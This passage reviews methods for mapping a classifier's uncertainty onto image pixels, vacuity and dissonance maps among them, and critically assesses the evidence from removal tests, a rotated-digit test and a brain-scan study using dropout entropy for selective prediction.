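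To make the vacuity map, the method draws a FullGrad map for each class, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by the belief in that class. It then adds up the results and subtracts the sum from 1. In the third row of the table, a hull pixel with a scaled value of 1 has a vacuity of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and a blank sky pixel with a value of 0 has a vacuity of 1. When one class has nearly all the belief, the vacuity map is close to the ordinary heat map with its values inverted. It correctly marks the sky as lacking evidence, even though the sky isn't what makes the model unsure.

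The dissonance map compares each pair of classes with beliefs above 0.1. At each pixel, it multiplies the average belief in the two classes, the average of their scaled map values, and a balance term that is 1 when those values are equal and falls towards 0 as they diverge. For one photograph of a cat, the classifier assigned a belief of 0.35 to "cat" and 0.37 to "dog". If both maps are 0.8 at a pixel, the dissonance there is 0.36 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.29. If the values are 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.36 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.07.

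This formula gives a dissonance of zero to any pixel that supports only one of the two classes, however strongly that pixel contributes to the conflict, so it can miss the conflict's source. Another photograph shows the Statue of Liberty below a parachutist. The classifier, which has no class for statues, was split between "parachute" and "church", and the evidence for the two came largely from different objects.

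### What the removal tests measured

*Visualizing Uncertainty* tested the maps on five sets of images, including brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. It removed pixels from highest value to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and compared the effects.

Removing low-vacuity pixels first raised the model's uncertainty more than removing high-vacuity pixels first. With FullGrad on CIFAR-10, the measure was 0.49 for the first order and 0.40 for the second. An ordinary heat map with its values reversed would be expected to give the same result, because low-vacuity pixels hold the evidence, and removing evidence makes a model less sure. If high-vacuity pixels cause uncertainty, removing them should make the model more certain. The paper also states this expectation, but comparing the two orders doesn't show that the model became more certain.

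The choice of images is another weakness. The tests used the correctly classified images with the highest belief, so they provide little evidence about the uncertain cases for which someone would want such a map. Conflict was rare among these images, with only five digits and 33 brain scans showing any dissonance. In most of the datasets, the dissonance maps identified pixels whose removal reduced the conflict, but on the brain scans the result depended heavily on the underlying method. The difference between the two orders was 0.38 with Integrated Gradients, 0.02 with FullGrad and −0.06 with SHAP.

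In a separate test, the researchers rotated a handwritten 9 in steps up to 180 degrees. Vacuity stayed high throughout, and dissonance peaked at angles where the digit began to resemble other digits. But the high vacuity is partly a result of training, because the model was trained to output maximum uncertainty for randomly rotated images.

The paper acknowledges a deeper limit. The beliefs come from the whole image, and the method only spreads them over the pixels. The maps therefore can't show that a dog's face alone might produce a belief of 0.9 and its body alone only 0.3. The proposed remedy is to cut the image into about 50 regions and run the model on each. That would take about 50 runs instead of one and create images with most of their content missing, but it would measure how the model responds to each region.

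### Do maps scatter when the model is wrong?

If heat maps look different when a model errs, people could use them to catch mistakes. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (July 2026), Sharma reports such a pattern for brain scans. Two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, classified each scan as showing one of three tumour types or no tumour. The heat tended to lie on the tumour when a network was right, and to scatter across the image or move off the tumour when it was wrong. The wrong predictions were also the ones with high entropy, a measure of the network's uncertainty.

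There is little evidence for this. The study shows eight maps, all from confident and correct predictions, and does not measure scatter for the errors. It also uses Grad-CAM for the ResNet and attention rollout for the transformer, and the two methods measure different things. Sharma describes the maps as qualitative aids that support no quantitative claim.

The pattern is still plausible, and it fits the more dispersed uncertainty that Prabhushankar and AlRegib measured for wrong answers. But scattered heat has at least two explanations. The network may have found no clear tumour and relied on weak evidence from many places, in which case the map is faithful. Or the network may have relied on something specific, and the method misrepresented it. Blocking the highlighted regions and checking whether the answer changes would help distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't test this.

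Sharma ran each network 20 times with dropout, calculated the entropy of the average prediction, and set aside the 5% of scans with the highest entropy for a radiologist. Accuracy on the rest rose from about 96% to 98% for both networks, and this useful result didn't depend on the maps. A map would be worth adding as a warning only if it caught errors that entropy misses. Measuring the maps' scatter in correct and incorrect cases with similar entropy would show whether it does.
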